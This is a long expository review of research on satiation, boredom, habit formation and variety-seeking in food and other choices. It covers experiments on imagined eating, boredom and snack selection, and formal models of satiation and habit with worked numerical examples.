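In *Thought for Food* (2010), Carey Morewedge, Young Eun Huh and Joachim Vosgerau asked people to imagine eating sweets one at a time before giving them real ones. According to Live Science's *To Eat Less, Imagine Every Bite*, people who had imagined eating 30 M&Ms then ate about 2 grams of real ones, while people who had imagined eating three ate about 4 grams. Another group imagined putting 30 coins into a laundry machine, which involves similar hand movements. Scientific American reports that they ate twice as many M&Ms as the people who had imagined eating 30. Imagining a different food did not have the same effect, so the effort of repeated imagining alone does not explain the result.

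Nothing had reached anyone's stomach or tongue, so digestion and tired taste receptors can't explain this result. Morewedge and colleagues found that people wanted the food less but did not find it less palatable. In the terms of Kahneman and colleagues, its decision utility fell while its experienced utility stayed about the same. The result is therefore better evidence that repetition can reduce wanting without reducing enjoyment than it is of satiation, though Redden counts it as satiation.

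Other researchers have repeated the experiment with mixed results. FORRT's *Thought for Food*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2018 attempt by Colin Camerer and colleagues as successful. They designed it to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. If there were no effect, a result this strong would occur less than once in a thousand attempts. In a 2019 paper in a Czech journal, another team found that what people imagined did not significantly affect how much they ate.

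Watching someone else eat may also cause satiation. In *Exploring the effects of habituation and scent in first-person 360-degree videos*, Li and Lee (2023) had 42 students watch clips on headsets, filmed from the point of view of a person eating M&Ms or putting coins into a laundry machine. Students who watched 30 M&Ms being eaten then ate an average of 2.7 grams of real ones, compared with 4.0 grams for those who watched three being eaten and 4.1 grams for those who watched only coins. In a second experiment, with 114 students, the number of repetitions mattered for the M&M clips but not for the coin clips.

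FORRT's *Changing the influence of portion size on consumer behavior via imagined consumption* lists a failed 2026 replication of a related claim, in which people who scored higher on a measure of simulated eating did not choose fewer French fries. That experiment compared people by how much they simulated eating, while Morewedge and colleagues varied the number of repetitions, so it doesn't directly count against their result. Repeatedly imagining eating probably makes people eat less, but only by a couple of grams of chocolate in these experiments.

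### When attention or meaning fails

Someone can also want to stop because she is bored. In *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), the psychologists Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson describe two causes of boredom, either of which is enough on its own. One is that she can't keep her attention on an activity because it demands too little or too much of her. The other is that the activity doesn't serve any goal she values. A student may be bored by a lecture on a subject she cares about because she can't follow it, or by one she follows easily because she sees no point in it.

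Across fourteen studies, 1,364 people did activities ranging from a simulation of air traffic control to simply thinking, and rated how bored they were. People were more bored when they had trouble concentrating and when the activity felt meaningless, and each predicted boredom independently of the other. These ratings alone can't show what causes what, since a person may decide that a task is meaningless because it bores her. But Westgate and Wilson also ran experiments that varied meaning and difficulty. People found the same dull task more boring when it did not earn a donation to charity, and they became bored when a task was too easy or too hard.

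Attention and boredom probably also affect each other. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) describes an experiment in which people did a long task that required constant attention. Lapses of attention early in the task seemed to lead to boredom, and boredom later predicted further lapses. The paper also points out that people can be bored while paying attention, as when an operator watches the feed from a military drone for hours.

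### The cost of staying

Another theory holds that people become bored when they are missing out on something better. An activity's opportunity cost is the value of whatever a person gives up to do it. On this theory, boredom is how a rising opportunity cost feels, and its unpleasantness pushes the person to switch activities.

Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment in which researchers left people alone with nothing to do but think. Some sat in an empty room, while others sat in a room with objects the researchers had forbidden them to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle. The second group was more bored. Both groups were allowed only to think, so repetition doesn't explain the difference. Many participants broke the rules, for instance by using the objects or getting up to pace.

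The Lego may have worked by raising expectations instead. Danckert and Elpidorou propose that a person is bored when she is less engaged than she wants to be, or engaged in the wrong way, and a room full of toys may make her want more engagement than an empty one does. Their proposal covers attention, meaning and opportunity costs, but it is hard to test, because it can fit almost any result if the level of engagement a person wants can vary freely. They suggest that researchers set people's expectations before the task begins, so that the results could contradict the theory.

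Three experiments presented at a conference gave the opportunity-cost theory only weak support. Changing how much an alternative task paid did not affect people's ratings of the task they were doing. Making the alternative more or less enjoyable did affect ratings such as boredom, but not people's speed or accuracy.

The theory also doesn't clearly separate boredom from effort and fatigue, which may reflect opportunity costs too. Someone filling in a difficult tax form gives up the same alternatives as someone filling in a tedious one, but the first feels strain and the second feels bored. *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* suggests that effort tracks the cost of an action, while boredom tracks how little information or reward it provides.

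### Boredom as a prompt to explore

A person who always eats at the best restaurant she knows is exploiting what she has learned. If she tries an unfamiliar restaurant, she is exploring. Tonight's dinner may well be worse, but she might find a much better place that she can return to for years. If she always explores, though, she never benefits from what she has found. Exploring is worth more when she has more time left to use what she learns, so it makes less sense on the last night of a holiday than on the first.

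Danckert, in *Boredom* (2019), suggests that boredom may signal when animals, including people, should switch between exploiting and exploring. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (2021), model this idea mathematically. They give each option a total value, which is the reward a person currently expects from it plus the value of the information she would gain by choosing it. In their model, she is bored when her current task has a lower total value than something else she could do.

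The value of information is usually too complicated to calculate exactly, so computer scientists use approximations. A common one is √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*), where *n* is the total number of choices so far and *nᵢ* is the number of times she has chosen option *i*. Suppose she has eaten out 100 times, 90 times at her usual restaurant and 10 times at another. The formula adds a bonus of about 0.32 to her usual restaurant and 0.96 to the other one. If she expects a dinner worth 0.8 at her usual restaurant and 0.5 at the other, the totals are 1.12 and 1.46, so she should try the other restaurant even though she expects a worse meal.

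Agrawal and colleagues show how this can produce boredom over time by simulating a choice between two options. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0 and rises or falls by 1 with equal probability on every turn, whether or not anyone chooses it. After one turn the changing option pays at most 1, so there is nothing to gain by checking it. After four turns there is a 5 in 16 chance that it pays 2 or more. Its expected payment is still 0, but checking it has become more valuable because a person can stay with it if it pays more than 1 and go back if it pays less.

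This differs from satiation because the familiar option gives a reward of 1 throughout and never becomes less enjoyable. The person leaves it because she has become less certain about the alternative. If she finds the alternative is worse, she can return immediately, while a sated person has to recover first.

Agrawal and colleagues support their theory with experiments by Andra Geana and colleagues, in which people predicted a series of numbers between 0 and 100. In one version the numbers clustered around an average, so people could learn to predict them better. In another they were completely random, so there was nothing to learn. In a third the experimenters told people each number in advance. People were less bored while their prediction errors were changing, a sign that they were still learning.

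In a second experiment, people could switch between the three versions. They spent the most time on the one they could learn, which was more informative but paid less than the one that gave them the answers. In a third experiment, people found their current task more boring if they expected a more interesting one later. Those who were more bored also explored more within the current task, even though they could not leave it for the interesting one.

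These results support a link between boredom and learning, but it is less certain that boredom helps people explore well. Danckert argues that people who are easily bored struggle both to start new activities and to stay with them, so they neither explore nor exploit very effectively. People may also explore too much even when they are free to choose. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people searching for money were drawn to unfamiliar parts of an environment even when exploring did not help them. They explain this with a model that combines attraction to novelty with optimism about finding larger rewards. If boredom works through the same attraction, it may often push people to explore when they would do better to stay.

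### Sated or bored?

A dinner guest who wants no more chicken is sated with it, but she isn't bored if she is still absorbed in the conversation. Someone at her first lecture in a language she doesn't understand may be bored within minutes, though nothing has been repeated and she had no enjoyment to lose.

In one theory, boredom does result from something like satiation, because people become bored when the intensity of their current feeling fades and then look for a different feeling, even an unpleasant one. In one experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people who had grown bored with pleasant images tended to choose unpleasant ones, and vice versa. The theory probably describes one common way people become bored, since repetitive tasks often cause boredom. But it doesn't explain why a new and confusing task can be boring, or why a familiar game can stay absorbing for hours.

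Satiation and boredom also differ in what relieves them. Someone tired of one food mainly needs a different food, while a bored person is less particular. *Boredom and curiosity* (2024) compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food can satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for something specific. On this comparison, a bored person will take up almost any activity that provides more information than her current one.

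A bored person may even choose something painful. Danckert and Elpidorou describe experiments in which some people left alone with their thoughts gave themselves electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. In other experiments, people shocked themselves more often when researchers had made them bored rather than sad. Satiation can explain why a pleasant activity loses its appeal, but not why someone would choose something she dislikes.

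Satiation and boredom also differ in how distraction affects them. People who did a hard memory task habituated more slowly to pizza, while people who have trouble concentrating on a task tend to be more bored by it. These results come from separate experiments, and the memory task also gave people something to do. A better test would measure both states in the same people, for example by having them eat the same snack during an easy task and a demanding one. If the two states have different causes, a demanding task that is not too hard should make people less bored and help them enjoy the snack for longer.

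Researchers can track habituation to food by measuring salivation, but boredom has no comparable bodily sign. Danckert and Elpidorou review studies in which bored people had high arousal, low arousal or a mixture of the two, and conclude that arousal cannot define boredom.

Satiation and boredom can affect the same behaviour in opposite ways. Satiation makes people eat less of a food, but boredom can make them overeat, as Danckert and Elpidorou note. The apple-eater might eat an eighth apple out of boredom, even though she is tired of apples. Someone who only counted the apples she ate would conclude that she still liked them.

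## How can satiation and habit be written into a model of choice?

The discounted utility model ignores past consumption, but giving each fruit a separate value after every possible history would be impractical. As a compromise, Manel Baucells and Rakesh Sarin's *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (2007) summarizes the past in a single number, the satiation level, which rises with consumption and decays with time.

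### The satiation level

In the discounted utility model, consuming an amount *x* is worth *v*(*x*) to a person. In Baucells and Sarin's model, she starts each period at a satiation level *y*, and consuming *x* is worth the increase in value from there:

value of *x* = *v*(*y* + *x*) − *v*(*y*)

next *y* = *γ*(*y* + *x*)

The curve of *v* flattens as consumption grows, so the same serving adds less when she starts from a higher level. *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of her satiation that lasts into the next period. To value a whole plan, she discounts each period's value and adds up the results, as in the original model.

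Suppose *v* is the square root and *γ* is 0.5. Her first apple is worth √1 − √0, or 1. The next day her satiation level is 0.5, so a second apple is worth √1.5 − √0.5, or about 0.52. If she waits one more day before eating it, the level drops to 0.25 and the apple is worth about 0.62.

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, a working paper that extends the model, point out that this approach handles consumption close together in time better than the discounted utility model does. Eating two slices of cake now should be worth about the same as eating one now and another a few seconds later, but the discounted utility model can value them differently. If utility is the square root of the number of slices eaten in a period, two slices at once are worth √2, or about 1.41. If a few seconds count as a new period, one slice followed by another is worth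 2, so she could gain pleasure just by pausing between slices. In the satiation model, almost no satiation fades in a few seconds, so *γ* is close to 1. The second slice then adds only about *v*(2) − *v*(1), and the total is about *v*(2) either way.

Over a very long wait, *γ* is close to 0 and the model gives the same results as discounted utility. *γ* can change with the length of a period, so that length matters less than it did before. If half of a person's satiation fades in a day, then *γ* is 0.5 for a day and about 0.71 for half a day.

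The model also changes how she should spread a fixed amount of one good over time. If she doesn't discount the future, she should consume equal amounts in every period under the original model, but under the satiation model she should consume more in the first and last periods and equal amounts in between. She can enjoy a large first helping because she starts out unsatiated, and a large last helping can't reduce her enjoyment of later ones because there are none.

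### Six days of apples and oranges

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler rule for choosing one option at a time. Each option's value is its base value minus an amount proportional to its own satiation level. The paper also lets the satiation level vary randomly, which the example below leaves out.

Suppose a fresh apple is worth 10 and a fresh orange 8, and the woman eats one fruit a day. For each fruit:

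value = base − 5 × satiation level

next level = 0.5 × (present level + 1 if eaten)

The table shows what happens if she picks the better fruit each day, and what she would get by eating apples every day.

| Day | Apple's level | Apple's value | Orange's level | Orange's value | Her pick | Value with apples every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 8.00 | apple | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0 | 8.00 | orange | 7.50 |
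| 3 | 0.25 | 8.75 | 0.50 | 5.50 | apple | 6.25 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 6.88 | 0.25 | 6.75 | apple | 5.63 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 5.94 | 0.13 | 7.38 | orange | 5.31 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 7.97 | 0.56 | 5.19 | apple | 5.16 |

Her six picks are worth about 49.0 in total, compared with about 39.8 for six days of apples. She switches to an orange on the second day although she likes fresh apples better, and she goes back to apples the next day because their value has partly recovered. If she eats only apples, their satiation level approaches 1 and their value approaches 5.

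This rule is a special case of Baucells and Sarin's model in which *v* is a parabola. For apples, *v*(*x*) = 12.5*x* − 2.5*x*² works, because *v*(*y* + 1) − *v*(*y*) equals 10 − 5*y*. With a parabola, each extra point of satiation lowers the value of eating an apple by the same amount, while with a square root the first points lower it the most.

Of the 64 possible ways to choose between the two fruits over six days, none gives a higher total than picking the better one each day. But this depends on the numbers. If a fresh orange were worth only 5, picking the better fruit each day would mean eating only apples, for a total of 39.8. Replacing the third apple with an orange would give her 1.25 less that day, but she would enjoy the later apples more, and her total would rise to about 43.0.

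Liu and colleagues prove that picking the best option each time is optimal if all the options have the same base value and satiate and recover in the same way. The person then cycles through them. When the options differ, she may have to plan ahead, which gets much harder as the number of days grows.

### Adding a habit

Satiation alone can't explain why someone who drinks coffee every day comes to want it more. Baucells and Sarin therefore add a second number, the habit level *r*, which is a running average of past consumption. Their working paper calls it "habituation", but it is nearly the opposite of what psychologists mean by that word. They published a later version of the model as *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation* (2010). The equations in the working paper are:

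value of *x* = *v*(*y* + *x* − *r*) − *v*(*y*)

next *r* = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*r*

next *y* = *γ*(*y* + *x* − *r*)

The number *α* sets how quickly she gets used to a new amount. She now judges what she consumes against what she is used to, so *v* also has to cover negative values, for when she consumes less than that. Baucells and Sarin borrow its shape from prospect theory, in which people compare outcomes with a reference point and losses weigh more than gains. In their examples, *v* is the square root of a gain, or −2.25 times the square root of the size of a loss.

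Suppose a person has one unit in the first period, and *α* and *γ* are each 0.5 when they apply. The table shows how much having a second unit in the next period is worth to her, and how much going without is worth. The difference between the two values measures how much she wants the unit, which Baucells and Sarin call her willingness to pay.

| What carries over | Having one unit | Having none | How much she wants it |
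|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Satiation | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Habit | 0.71 | −1.59 | 2.30 |
| Both | 0.29 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

With habit alone, she enjoys the second unit less than the first but wants it more than twice as much, because going without has become unpleasant. This is how a coffee drinker can want each cup more and enjoy it less. With both satiation and habit, her enjoyment drops the most, yet she wants the unit exactly as much as she would if nothing carried over, so someone who looked only at her choices would see no effect of the past.

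Satiation and habit usually take effect at different speeds. Baucells and Sarin expect satiation to matter more over days and habit over longer periods. In one of their examples, a person consumes one unit per period, and her willingness to pay for it first falls as she satiates and then rises as the habit forms. They suggest that a newcomer to opera or spicy food may follow a similar pattern.

In this model, habit also protects against satiation, because only consumption above the habit level adds to satiation. The paper gives the example of a listener used to classical music, who can enjoy it all day, while a beginner soon has enough. This is plausible for music but fits less well with the refugees in Sudan, who tired of their rations.

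Someone who goes without a habitual good can reach a satiation level below zero, which Baucells and Sarin interpret as craving. A unit that relieves the craving is worth more than usual. At a satiation level of −1 and a habit level of 0, one unit is worth 2.25, compared with 1 for someone with no craving.

They use this to work out how to get the most pleasure at a single moment. Suppose a person has 100 units to spend over ten periods, with *α* at 0.3 and *γ* at 0.5. Saving everything for the last period gives a peak of 10. Consuming 26 units five periods before the end, then nothing until a final 74, gives a peak of 12. But the wait is unpleasant, and by the same equations the second plan is worth about 6.4 in total, compared with 10 for saving everything.

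Satiation and habit have opposite effects on how a person should choose between goods. Baucells and Sarin work out the best plan for ten periods when good A can cause satiation and habit, and good B is worth half as much but causes neither. With only satiation, the person should alternate between A and B until near the end. With only habit, she should choose A every time. With both, she should alternate for six periods and then settle on A. They compare this to someone who plays golf and tennis but gradually gives up tennis.

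Small changes in the strength of habit can change the best plan. If three equally good options satiate at the same rate and *α* is 0.01 or less, the best plan is to rotate among all three. At 0.05 it is to alternate between any two, and at 0.1 or more it is to choose any one and stay with it. Two people who start with the same tastes may therefore end up with different habits because of a chance first choice.

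### When use raises the want

Economists had written models of growing wants long before this. The best known is Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In this theory, according to *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015), a summary of a later paper, a consumer's utility depends on how much of the addictive good she consumes now, how much she consumes of other goods, and her "stock of addictive capital". Like a satiation level, this stock carries the effects of past consumption forward, but a larger stock makes her want the next unit more rather than less.

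Becker and Murphy call the addict rational because she follows a consistent plan to maximise her utility over time. A smoker, for example, takes into account that smoking today will make her want to smoke tomorrow, but may smoke anyway because the pleasure is worth it to her.

In Becker and Murphy's theory, strong addictions can have unstable steady states, where a small change grows. For example, a smoker might stay at ten cigarettes a day as long as nothing disturbs her. After a stressful week at twelve a day, her stock of past smoking is larger, so she wants more and smokes more, which increases the stock again. An illness that cuts her to eight could start the same process in reverse, until she quits. Becker and Murphy also conclude that people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly, which makes sense if every cigarette keeps up the desire for the next one.

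The philosopher Jon Elster objects that the theory doesn't fit the ambivalence of many addicts, who wish they had more self-control. A person carrying out her own best plan should have no such wish. The theory can still help predict consumption, but a smoker's purchases don't show that she is content with the plan behind them.

Economists also use milder forms of habit in models of everyday spending. They usually subtract part of last period's consumption from this period's before calculating utility. If the strength of habit is 0.4 and a household consumed 100 last year, 100 this year counts as only 60. Because utility rises more steeply at 60 than at 100, the household gains more from an extra unit than it would without the habit.

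Havranek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2017), in *Habit formation in consumption*, collected 597 estimates of the strength of habit from 81 published studies. Zero means no habit, and values closer to 1 mean a stronger one. The average was 0.4, but studies of whole economies averaged 0.6 and studies of individual households or people averaged 0.1. The gap was still 0.5 after they accounted for 30 other features of the studies.

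*Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova, 2015), an earlier version of the analysis, explains that researchers often get these numbers by testing whether growth in spending in one period predicts growth in the next, after accounting for factors such as income and interest rates. At a strength of 0.4, extra growth of 10% this year predicts extra growth of about 4% next year. Results differ widely even among well-known studies. Jeffrey Fuhrer's study of the whole economy put the strength between 0.8 and 0.9, while Karen Dynan found no habit in household data.

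The household figure is more relevant to changes within a single person, and it suggests that habit has a weak effect. Spending in national data may seem habitual for other reasons. Some of the studies, for instance, measure how people respond to other people's consumption. In the 2015 analysis, those estimates were about 0.2 higher than estimates of people's response to their own past consumption.

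A low estimate is not evidence of satiation either. Some estimates are negative, meaning that high growth in one period predicts low growth in the next. Satiation would produce this pattern, but Havránek and colleagues attribute it to durable goods. Someone who buys shoes in March doesn't need another pair in April, even if she likes shoes as much as ever. Durability may also explain why monthly data show weaker habits than annual data, though the same difference would appear if satiation mattered over weeks and habit over years.

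Most of these studies measure total spending or spending on a broad category such as food, so they cannot detect people switching from one food to another. A household's food spending could be strongly habitual even if its members tire of each dish within days.

### What choices must look like

Another way to evaluate a model is to ask what conditions on a person's choices would justify it. Economists call these conditions axioms, and Dolgopolov and colleagues give a set of them for preferences that depend on how often a person has chosen each option.

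The first axiom is that repeating a whole history of choices does not change a person's preferences. For example, an apple is equally desirable after "apple, orange" and after "apple, orange, apple, orange". The second axiom is that the order of past choices does not affect preferences either. Preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if they depend on past choices only through the share that went to each option.

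Under another axiom, her desire for an apple doesn't depend on which other options she chose in the past. A past orange affects it exactly as much as a past pear would. The value of an apple then depends only on the share of her past choices that were apples. Under a further axiom, "taste for variety", one more past apple never makes the next apple more desirable, so the value of an apple never rises as that share grows.

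Under a few more axioms, preferences take a very simple form:

value of an option = its intrinsic value × (1 − its share of past choices)

If apples have an intrinsic value of 10 and oranges 8, and half of her past choices were apples, an apple is now worth 5 and an orange 4. She chooses an apple, which increases the apple's share and lowers its value. In the long run, five-ninths of her choices are apples, and at that share the two fruits are equally attractive.

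One of the additional axioms, "consistency", limits how differently options can satiate. If she prefers an apple after one history to an orange after another history of the same length, she must still prefer the apple when one more apple is added to the first history and one more orange to the second. The axiom would fail if she tired of apples much faster than of oranges. Such differences seem common, since the men who tasted drinks for six days lost their liking for only some of them.

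The assumption that repeating a history makes no difference implies, even more strangely, that an apple is equally desirable after one apple, seven or a hundred, because apples make up all of the history in each case. But in the smell experiment, people who liked the two smells at first enjoyed them less as the session went on, even though each smell's share of the history stayed at about half for most of the session. The number of repetitions therefore seems to matter as well as the share of the history.

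The axiom about order conflicts with most of the evidence on recovery. If only lifetime shares mattered, one more chicken lunch after thousands of other meals would have had almost no effect on the students' liking for chicken. Starting the history at the beginning of lunch could avoid this problem, but then the model would need a rule for when histories start.

Dolgopolov and colleagues show that the model can't be repaired by assuming that only recent choices matter. Suppose only the last ten choices count, and a person's history contains both apples and oranges. The axioms imply that repeating this history ten times and rearranging it leaves her preferences unchanged. Her history is then equivalent to one of only apples, if the last ten choices are arranged to be apples, and also to one of only oranges, if they are arranged to be oranges. Every history is therefore equivalent to every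 other, and the past has no effect. A model that gives recent choices more weight has to give up an axiom, as models with a decaying satiation level do.

The frequency model does better than the linear rule on how recovery depends on the amount consumed. After seven days of apples, it takes seven days of oranges to bring the apple's share down to a half, and after seventy days of apples it takes seventy. This fits the suggestion that a heavier dose takes longer to wear off, though the evidence for that is weak. Under the linear rule with the numbers above, satiation is close to its maximum after seven apples, so seventy take hardly any longer to wear off.

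The axiom about other options also seems false for food, because satiation spreads to similar foods. The linear rule has the same weakness, because each fruit has its own level and eating a pear doesn't change the value of an apple. One could add a term for how much satiation with one option carries over to another, but there would then be many more numbers to estimate.

Taste for variety holds in many experiments but not all, since people sometimes grow to like things they disliked at first. Dolgopolov and colleagues allow for this with an alternative axiom, under which an option's value can rise with its share up to some point and then fall, as with a new song. A separate axiom, "familiarity", covers options that never become less desirable with use.

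### Estimating how fast tastes recover

Under the linear rule, three accurate ratings would be enough to find all the numbers for a fruit. Suppose the woman rates a fresh apple 10, an apple the day after eating one 7.5, and an apple after waiting one more day 8.75. The base is 10. The drop shrinks from 2.5 to 1.25 in a day, so *γ* is 0.5. The drop was 2.5 when the satiation level was 0.5, so each unit of satiation lowers the rating by 5. In practice, ratings are noisy, and this method assumes that a rating point means the same anywhere on the scale.

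The lunch ratings of Rolls and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this kind. Liking for the food people had eaten was down 0.97 points after two minutes and 0.83 after twenty. If the drop keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, half of it will be gone after about 80 minutes and nearly all of it by the next day. The estimate uses only two averages, and other experiments found even less recovery within an hour. But it fits the finding that people who ate macaroni once a week did not tire of it.

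But the refugees who had eaten the same rations for six months rated them about a point lower than the newcomers did. With such fast decay, six months of rations should have had about the same effect as a few days. A much slower decay could explain the difference, but then people should also tire of weekly macaroni. To fit both results, a model probably needs one satiation level that fades within hours and another that builds up over months.

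Baucells and Sarin's habit level, which changes slowly, only partly fills this gap. It explains why people would enjoy a regular food less, but it also implies that they would find it hard to go without. The refugees often traded their rations for smaller amounts of other food, which looks more like slow satiation than habit, although a need for variety in nutrients may have contributed.

Puig (2022), in *Taste for Variety*, criticises most earlier models for tying the speed of satiation to the speed of recovery. Under the linear rule above, each day with an apple moves the value of apples halfway to its minimum, and each day without one moves it halfway back to its full level. Changing *γ* changes both speeds. Puig suggests that someone might tire of oysters quickly and recover slowly, but tire of chocolate slowly and recover quickly. In Puig's model, each time a person consumes something,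 its value is multiplied by one number, and a second, independent number sets how fast that value recovers.

Even in a model with a separate recovery rate, recovery depends only on time, whereas in the chorus experiment it also depended on what people remembered. None of these models includes this effect of memory, so a decay rate estimated in one situation may not hold in another.

Researchers can also estimate these numbers from choices. In Puig's theory, each option after each history has exactly one sum of money that a person would accept to give it up. If the woman would accept $2 to give up an apple before eating one but only $1.50 afterward, and values each dollar equally, eating the first apple has reduced the value of another by a quarter. Asking her again after different waits would show how fast the value returns. This method avoids rating scales, but people would need to answer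 accurately about very small sums.

Baucells and Zhao's *Everything in Moderation* (2020) gives axioms for the satiation model and a method for estimating its parameters from how fast people choose to consume something. Until then, they write, researchers did not know how to measure the starting level of satiation or its rate of decay. They describe their method as a proof of concept. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, Baucells says they wanted to know how much time has to pass before people enjoy something again.

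The models have had few direct tests. In their working paper, Baucells and Sarin choose values of *α* and *γ* and show what their equations imply, but they don't fit those values to anyone's behaviour. Puig argues that companies' sales records contain enough information to estimate the history-dependent model, but presents the method as a starting point.

Puig describes brand loyalty experiments from the 1960s that support the general idea. People chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products. They tried all of them at first and later alternated among a few favourites, and prices, promotions and product design did not explain the switching. This resembles Baucells and Sarin's example in which the best plan is to alternate between two of three goods.

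But Puig notes that people may instead alternate because they need stimulation, and that the equations work equally well on that interpretation. Someone could fit the model to a year of purchases and correctly predict the next one without knowing whether the shopper enjoyed each product less or was bored. Ratings of enjoyment, alongside the choices, would help distinguish these explanations.

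## Do people foresee how their own tastes will change?

To shop well on Monday for six days of apples and oranges, a person has to know in advance how fast she will tire of each fruit and how fast her liking for it will return. Becker and Murphy's rational smoker has this kind of knowledge. Around 1990, psychologists began testing whether real people have it.

### A week of yogurt

In *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992), people ate plain yogurt every day for a week while listening to the same short piece of music. On the first day, they rated both and predicted how much they would like each at the end of the week.

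People most often predicted that their liking would fall. *Wouldn't It Be Nice?* (Loewenstein and Schkade, 1997) reports that they were right about the ice cream. The yogurt eaters also expected to like the yogurt less, but by the end of the week they liked it more, or at least disliked it less. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) reports that liking for the music fell less than people had predicted.

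A person could make all of these predictions without considering her own tastes, just by assuming that things get worse with repetition. That assumption holds for ice cream but fails when repeated exposure increases liking (the mere exposure effect), as may have happened with the yogurt.

People were no better at predicting how they would differ from one another. Some came to like the yogurt more and others less, by varying amounts, but the change a person predicted had little or no correlation with the change they experienced.

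Measurement error may explain some of this failure. A change in liking is the difference between two ratings, and random error in both would weaken the correlation even if people had some insight. But Loewenstein and Schkade warn that predictions can be self-fulfilling, and that people may repeat an earlier prediction instead of consulting their feelings. Both problems would have strengthened the correlation, yet it was close to zero. Kahneman and Snell also found that tastes were fairly stable over the week, so people who knew what they liked on Monday could still guess reasonably well what they would like on Sunday, even though they couldn't tell how their liking would change.

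### Three snacks at once

Shoppers make similar predictions when they buy several items for later. In 1990 Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks to eat on three different days. Some chose all three on the first day, while others chose one each day. Of those who chose in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose day by day.

Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students, who chose from six snacks, such as Snickers bars and tortilla chips, for three weekly classes. Of the 56 who simply chose in advance, 25 picked three different snacks, compared with 3 of the 41 who chose each week. Researchers call this difference "diversification bias".

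Choosing variety might not be a bias, because people have good reasons to do it. A student who isn't sure what she likes can take three different snacks to avoid getting a bad one three times. She may also want to find out which is best. Read and Loewenstein tested both explanations by giving some students a taste of every snack before they chose. These students had less to be unsure about and less to learn, but they chose just as much variety. Promising other students a taste of every snack right after choosing made no significant difference either.

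Alternatively, the students who chose each week may have wanted variety too, but forgotten what they had already eaten. Read and Loewenstein told one group at the start that there would be three choices, and reminded them each week of their earlier choices. They picked an average of 1.66 different snacks, compared with 1.61 for students who had no reminder.

The students who chose in advance also seemed to regret it. In the second and third weeks, the experimenters asked whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted to change at least once, and 31 of those would have ended up with less variety. With six snacks available, random changes would usually have increased variety. But the students knew their answers would not change which snack they got.

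People partly foresee how little variety they will want. Another group chose one snack and predicted what they would choose in the next two weeks. They predicted an average of 1.90 different snacks, while students who chose weekly averaged 1.61 and those who chose in advance averaged about 2.3. But the group that made predictions went on to choose 1.94 different snacks, more than students who had made no predictions, perhaps because they treated their predictions as a plan.

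### Treating a week like an hour

Read and Loewenstein propose that people underestimate how much time will pass between snacks, an error they call "time contraction". Eating three Snickers bars is unappealing in one afternoon but not over three weeks, so if a student choosing in advance imagines the bars close together, she will expect to tire of them and choose something else.

They represent this with a number *λ* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the actual wait. Suppose half of a person's remaining satiation fades each day. After a week, less than 1% is left. If *λ* is 0.25, she treats the seven days as 1.75 and expects about 30% of her satiation to remain. If there is no wait, she makes no error, whatever the value of *λ*.

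The order in which students scheduled their snacks gives some support to this idea. A student who picks two of her favourite snack and one of another, and expects to be tired of the favourite a week later, should put the other snack in the middle. About 65% of the students who chose two of a kind in advance did this, compared with 28% of those who chose week by week. A random order would put it there a third of the time. But students may also have put the other snack in the middle because it looked neater.

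If people overlook the time between one serving and the next, drawing attention to it should make them choose less variety. Read and Loewenstein asked 122 graduate students which snacks they would want on three consecutive days and in three consecutive weeks. Students asked about weeks first chose an average of 2.17 different snacks for the three weeks, while those asked about days first chose 1.90. With real snacks and 61 other students, the averages were 2.29 and 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking about days and then weeks may also suggest to students that their answers should differ.

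Time contraction can't explain all of the extra variety. On Halloween in 1993, the researchers offered children Milky Way and Three Musketeers bars at two houses. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, only 12 got one of each, although the houses were less than a minute apart and the children had no chance to eat in between. The children seem to have followed a rule of mixing things chosen together. The rule probably did them little harm, since the two bars are similar and about half the children would have got one of each by choosing at random.

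When adults make several choices at once, they also seem to apply rules to the whole set. Read, Loewenstein and Colin Camerer asked people to imagine a week-long conference and decide in advance how many rich bread puddings to order. People who planned the whole week at once ordered 2.3 on average, while those who planned the weekdays and the weekend separately ordered 4. This suggests that people allow themselves a certain number of treats per plan, however many days it covers.

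### Leaving a favourite song

People may choose too much variety even when they are not planning ahead. In Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman's *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (1999), people switched to options they enjoyed less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. The experiments found no evidence that switching to a worse song made the favourite sound better by contrast.

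In one of these experiments, people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song fifteen times in quick succession and enjoyed it much less after about six plays. Switching to another song is a mistake only if they would enjoy it even less than the repeated favourite.

The researchers' other explanation is memory. When people looked back on whole sequences, they tended to favour varied ones, even those that included songs they liked less. This could keep people from learning from experience, because someone who remembers a mixed playlist as better than it was will probably make another.

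Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *How Variety Alters Experience*, reanalysed data from one of the song experiments and found that people with a more varied set of songs to choose from picked worse songs, but enjoyed any given song more than they would have with a less varied set. Overall, they still liked what they heard less than people with a less varied set did.

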